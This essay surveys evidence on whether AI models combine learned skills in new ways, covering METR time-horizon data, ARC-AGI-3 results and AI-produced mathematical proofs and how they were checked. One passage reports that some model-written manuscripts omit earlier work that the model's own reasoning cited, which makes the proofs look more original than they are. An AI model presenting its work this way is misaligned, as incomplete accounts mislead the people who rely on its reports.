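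The study measures single concepts, but combinations of concepts are much rarer. If two concepts each appear in one image in 10,000, a collection of 400 million has about 40,000 images of each. If they occur independently, only about four images show both. A model that had to learn the combination from examples would have almost nothing to learn from, whereas one that could combine the separate concepts could learn from the 40,000 images of each.

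Reasoning in text may depend less on exact matches. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to estimate how a model's answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. The study covered models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, but those for mathematical questions usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. Many of the latter showed how to solve the same kind of problem with formulas or code. The same documents tended to influence the answers to several questions that differed only in their numbers.

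This is evidence against the view that models answer such questions by retrieving stored answers. It is consistent with composition, but also with a model that has seen the whole procedure demonstrated and fills in new numbers. The sample was also a small part of the training data, so relevant answers could have been elsewhere in the data, though a sample that small should also have missed the answers to factual questions.

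Teaching procedures directly may help models learn other skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short first stage of training on abstract, rule-generated data improved later learning of language, code and mathematics at several model sizes. This suggests that the type of data matters, and the type usually changes with scale because developers rarely add more of exactly the same text.

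### Time horizons and the half-life model

The best-known evidence about long chains in frontier models comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that both horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

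Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why models fail more often on longer tasks. If a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, which makes the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long. This is what one would expect if a task were a series of small steps, each of which had to succeed, and the model rarely recovered from a mistake.

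In METR's results, the ratio was higher and grew with newer models. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate throughout a task, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks. METR's estimate implies only 80% success on 27-minute tasks, so Opus 4.5 was worse at short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

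Measurement error probably explains some of this gap. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more before METR (2026) increased the number to 31, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that errors in the human times push 80% horizons down and 50% horizons up for the strongest models. Correcting for this might reduce those models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but that estimate is very uncertain.

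### Do long tasks get easier as they go on?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis in which a model becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has worked successfully. He still found Opus 4.5 puzzling, because the new analysis gave it much the same pattern as other models despite its unusual ratio.

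Ord's new view, if right, is encouraging for composition. A model that gets through the early steps might have found a good plan, or might be repairing its mistakes. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 20 minutes for 30% of tasks and 10 hours for the other 70%. The overall 80% horizon is then 26 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. In this example, no task becomes easier as the model works through it, and nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind.

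*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that when the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, the type of curve METR fits is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. If it always succeeds on the same half, two attempts at a random task both succeed 50% of the time. If it has a 50% chance on every task and the attempts are independent, both succeed only 25% of the time. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Success therefore depends more on which task the model gets than on chance errors along the chain.

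For the five strongest models in the original data, Zhao estimates that the failure rate rises during a task. This result is much less stable in the larger suite, where it disappears for all ten of the strongest models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The estimated rise could also mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a human needs. The paper relies on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it.

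*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, but its projections are hard to interpret. Its average reliability of 61% per step would mean about 2% success over eight steps, but the paper projects 42%, perhaps because it averages over very different systems.

Data from everyday work at OpenAI also show success rates declining slowly as tasks get longer. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The half-life model predicts only about 21% for the longer tasks. But staff choose which tasks to delegate, and may well give agents only the long tasks that seem suitable.

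### Why the trend can't isolate composition

AI systems' time horizons, the length of tasks they can finish, have kept growing. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026) reports second-hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

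Part of this growth could come from better composition, but a model can also complete longer tasks because more of each task has become familiar. Suppose a model gets each of a task's 60 steps right 99% of the time, so it finishes the task 55% of the time. Further training teaches it to carry out common groups of six steps as single routines, each with 99% reliability. The task now consists of ten routines, and the model finishes it 90% of the time. Its horizon has grown sixfold even though it is no better at joining one unit to the next.

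The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of how many steps a model has to combine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

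Performance also depends on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. METR found a similar divide. According to the summary of its November update in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker where success depends on judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. RL works best where a program can check the answer, so we would expect this pattern if training on particular kinds of task drives much of the trend. A general improvement in composition should produce more even gains across tasks, unless the weaker areas depend on skills that the models still lack.

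Performance at work may also be improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on data from OpenAI and Google, argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and fewer of its tasks resemble those developers can train on.

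Successive frontier models differ in size, pretraining data, RL and harness at once, and their developers publish little about any of these. To isolate composition, a researcher would need to train models of several sizes on the same known data, then test them on tasks that each contain the previous one, such as the first one, two and four hours of a single project. Testing each part separately would show whether the larger models had become better at the parts or at combining them.

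## New tasks and unsolved problems given to frontier models

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model on known data, but they can give it tasks that had no published solution when its developers trained it. Some are puzzles that test makers invent and keep private, and others are questions mathematicians have tried and failed to answer.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many puzzles combine several rules. For example, the solver might have to cut out the framed part of a grid and then recolour its shapes according to a key outside the frame. The rules change from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering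 old answers helps very little. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, at least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games.

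At first, every frontier model tested scored below 1%. The foundation studied 160 runs by two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, the models identified the effects of single actions but didn't combine them into a plan. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. This is a compositionality gap in a new setting, though Opus also had to discover the goal, which is given in the tests of two-step questions.

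The models also misidentified new games as old ones and drew the wrong conclusions from success. GPT-5.5 identified a game about key combinations as Breakout, an arcade game with a ball and a paddle. Opus cleared the first level of another game using a wrong theory, that a click teleports its character, when the game was about pushing and matching shapes. It treated clearing the level as proof of the theory and got stuck on the next one.

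Scores have risen sharply since then. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores are far above any in the 160 runs, so the failures in those runs are no longer representative of the strongest models.

The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which allows fairer comparisons between models from different developers. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A player in a long game has to keep track of what earlier moves revealed, so managing that information better probably explains much of the gap. If so, Astra could usually combine its discoveries into a plan when it still had access to them.

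It's less clear how new the games were to Astra. The games behind the official scores aren't public, but the format has been known since the release, and a developer could build thousands of similar games to train a model on with RL. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training data, so outsiders can't tell a general improvement from practice on this kind of game.

### Finding the rule behind a sequence

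Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using a test they published in *Nature Communications*. Zenil discusses the test in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

Zenil's team tested models including ChatGPT and DeepSeek on abstraction, on working backwards from data to whatever produced them, and on predicting and generating short sequences. The test treats intelligence as the ability to compress data and predict from it. For example, a thousand terms of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 can be described very briefly as "start at 1 and keep doubling", but a typical random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. A system that finds the short description of a sequence can also predict the next term, which it couldn't do by only storing the terms.

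Newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers have been tuning models to tests built around human abilities, which makes the models look more intelligent without improving this deeper skill. That would fit the uneven gains across task types in METR's results. But Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction, and a model can fall well short of that and still combine skills in new ways. The interview also predates the large gains on ARC-AGI-3.

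Zenil has moved somewhat towards the view that pattern matching and more data can achieve a lot. But he argues that the systems now solving old mathematical problems are no longer just language models, because they are connected to symbolic software that follows explicit rules. This is the earlier dispute over whether to credit the model or the system. Symbolic software can reject wrong steps in a proof, but a correct proof also requires proposing the right ones.

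### Unsolved problems and forgotten solutions

If a problem is really unsolved, no training document contains its complete solution. But a problem can be listed as open and still have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

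The 2026 results are much stronger. Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, which was about 60 years old. The problem concerns primitive sets, such as {6, 10, 15}, in which no number divides another. According to Nautilus, the model supplied the main logical step and leading mathematicians verified it.

### The unit distance proof

The best-documented case is a proof that OpenAI announced in May 2026. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance one. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives more such pairs. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 16 exactly one unit away.

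Numbers that can be written as such a sum in more ways give each point more partners, but they also need a larger grid. The number of partners therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, for some fixed δ > 0. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling the number of points multiplies the pairs by 2^1.014, about 1% more than double. The true maximum remains unknown.

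The model's tools came from algebraic number theory. Points of a square grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi with whole-number a and b, and 65 is a sum of two squares in two different ways because of how numbers factorise in that system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Number theorists have long studied richer systems of this kind. In Sawin's account, described in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the obvious approach of taking larger and larger pieces of one richer system only leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed within each system and moved to ever richer systems. Sawin writes that it wasn't obvious to any human why that switch should work.

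Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. One of them was Bloom, who lists what a person would have needed in order to find it:

- Serious time spent on the problem.
- A willingness to bet against Erdős and attempt a disproof.
- The wish to carry the original construction over to other number systems.
- Enough knowledge of class field theory, a specialised part of number theory.

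The model, he writes, combined "superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery".

### Recombination or new ideas?

An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted in 2026 concludes that the model cleverly applied existing ideas from several fields but introduced no new techniques. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, largely agrees, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The magazine adds that the tools weren't new, although their use on this problem apparently was.

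A model that joins known tools into a proof nobody had written has combined learned skills in a way its training data didn't show, at least at the level of the whole argument. People often cite the use of known tools as a reason to be less impressed, but for the question of composition, it is closer to a reason to be more impressed. It should disappoint only someone who wants models to invent new atomic skills. Sawin's comments also suggest that the crucial switch was hard to foresee.

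OpenAI's later releases provide far more material, including 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems published in October 2026. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of these groups, chosen because their problems were famous, and tried to distinguish new proof techniques from old ones. Many proofs applied an established theorem in an unfamiliar area. One argument about Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, relies on a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points, which apparently no one had used for this purpose before.

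Xie classes other devices as simply "new", a label that covers any structure or style of proof without a known precedent, even if all its parts are classical. A "new" device may therefore also be a combination of known parts, and the same ambiguity arises over whether Yuan and colleagues' model learned a new skill. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the largest ones in modern mathematics.

The grades are tentative because AI systems did the initial reading and the literature searches were incomplete. Some manuscripts don't mention closely related earlier work. For example, a proof about charged particles moving near the speed of light uses an idea related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript never mentions it, so a reader who saw only the manuscript would overestimate the proof's originality.

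The strongest case for new ideas may be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces part of Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to a suitable analogue, and that Claude then made dozens of contributions that amazed him. His example involves theta lifts, an existing method for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed chaining √X theta lifts to study a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would take a thousand lifts.

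Each operation in that chain is already known, but Alpöge expected the proposed length to astonish other mathematicians. The argument also derives from an older proof by Stepanov. Insisting that such a step must be either recombination or a new idea seems artificial.

### What has been checked

Mathematicians can't read hundreds of long manuscripts quickly, so the labs often supply computer-checked proofs in Lean, such as those AlphaProof produces. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the paper.

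In September, OpenAI released a Lean-certified solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Results without a Lean proof are riskier. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three such manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error.

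The table lists some of the other claims, which people and machines have checked to varying degrees. The entry on VP ≠ VNP comes from Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

| Claim (2026) | Machine checking | Human checking | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, exists mathematically (OpenAI, October) | None made public | Five physicists have the 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI hasn't released | Hindustan Times |
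| The Riemann Hypothesis is true (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean proof, which the Lean community has reportedly verified | Alpöge worked on the proof himself | thezvi |
| VP ≠ VNP: some easily defined polynomials have no efficient formula-like computation (OpenAI and Anthropic, November) | Lean proofs from both, and Anthropic's passed three independent checkers | No full review documented | Root.cz |
| Multiplying n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 operations (OpenAI, October) | Not the main evidence here | Several mathematicians proved it again by their own methods | Maier |
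| It also takes at least about n^2.25 operations (OpenAI, November) | Lean proof for methods without division, with no independent run reported by 30 November | No public specialist assessment by then | Maier |

The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now assumes proofs from either lab are correct unless he learns otherwise, because the labs have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean. This assumption is reasonable, particularly for the formalised results, but it doesn't verify any individual proof.

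### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which hundreds of papers in computer science take as a starting point. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Imagine n on/off switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and ETH states that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's algorithm counts all the valid settings in about

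2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, for some constant C. The exponent eventually falls below δn for every fixed δ, so ETH is false if the proof is right.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm, assuming the proof is correct. Counting is much easier if the switches can be divided into teams with no rules linking them, because each team can be counted separately and the results multiplied. Hard problems don't split this way, so the algorithm gradually changes the rules until they nearly do, then works back from there.

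Suppose three switches must obey two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the second rule replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into one part with three valid settings and another with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. Someone who knows this value and the slope of −2 can extrapolate back to T = 0 and recover the original count of 5.

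Real problems produce a much more complicated curve. The algorithm recovers it with Hermite interpolation, an established way to reconstruct a curve from its values and slopes. It also uses error-correcting codes and sparsification, a known method for turning a problem with many rules into several problems with few rules each. The difficult part is finding a construction that keeps the overhead of all these techniques low at once. This is composition in the strict sense, since each technique works on what another has produced.

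The result has no practical use so far. If C were 3, the method would beat trying every setting only if there were more than about 10^126 switches. Dias and Lima also traced the constants in another version of the proof. For problems with a limited number of rules per switch, they found a guaranteed gain only when the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

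OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their warning not to treat their participation as certification.

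Other evidence makes an error less likely. Anthropic published its own refutation with Lean files hours after OpenAI's announcement. It says a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* gives the same date for OpenAI's result. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation had appeared by 28 November. If two separately trained models found the result on the same day, the ideas needed were probably all in the published literature and within reach of a good enough search.

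### A theorem inside another proof

On 4 December, New Scientist reported that OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contained a second important result, which the company hadn't announced. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes the discovery by Williams and Or Zamir, of Tel Aviv University. The result concerns Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) and the task of checking whether a list contains a repeated item.

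For general circuits, researchers had proved only that certain explicit tasks need a number of gates proportional to the input size n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) lists the best such bounds as about 3.1n, and 3.5n in a recent preprint. The OpenAI paper appears to show that checking for repeats takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive a, which exceeds any fixed multiple of n for large enough n.

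Maier's account of the matrix proof shows why such a bound would appear in it. If someone could multiply matrices faster than the claimed limit, they could use the same method repeatedly to compress networks that check for duplicates, until the networks were smaller than a separate lower bound allows. That is a contradiction, so no such method exists. The proof uses one hard theorem to establish another in a seemingly unrelated area.

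This bound is less well established than the main result. OpenAI didn't present it separately, and the Lean work doesn't fully verify it. A preprint of 4 December states a bound of this kind on its own, but it hasn't been peer reviewed. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result's importance. If the bound holds up, the model produced and used an important theorem, but people had to recognise its importance.

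### Selection, search and help

In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on topics from sphere packing to group theory. OpenAI chose which successes to announce. Willison (2026) notes that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but didn't say how many others it had tried without success. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would suggest a very reliable system, while ten from 1,000 would mean a success rate of 1% and a total bill of up to $2 million.

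The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a similar objection to the unit distance proof. OpenAI had probably searched through many Erdős problems before finding one its model could solve, and it hadn't shown that earlier models would have failed. A mathematician soon got the same result from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already public. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* cites a November study in *PNAS* in which that model reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. But anyone who tried after May knew that the conjecture was false and that a current model could disprove it, which removes much of the difficulty Bloom listed.

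These objections matter a great deal for estimating how reliable the models are, but less for whether a model can ever combine skills in a new way, because one verified success is enough to show that it can. A model can guess a short competition answer, but it can't plausibly guess a long, correct proof.

A challenge called First Proof dealt with selective reporting more directly by fixing its list of problems in advance, so that nobody could hide the failures. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research questions that they thought unlikely to have appeared in training data, and gave entrants a week to answer them with their models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

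A new question may still have a solution whose steps appeared together in an earlier proof. Outsiders can't check this for the strongest models because they can't search the training data. They could repeat the First Proof challenge with a model like Olmo 3, whose training data are public, and look for documents that already combine the methods used in each successful proof. A weaker model like this would solve fewer problems, but researchers could tell much more clearly how far each success went beyond the model's training data.
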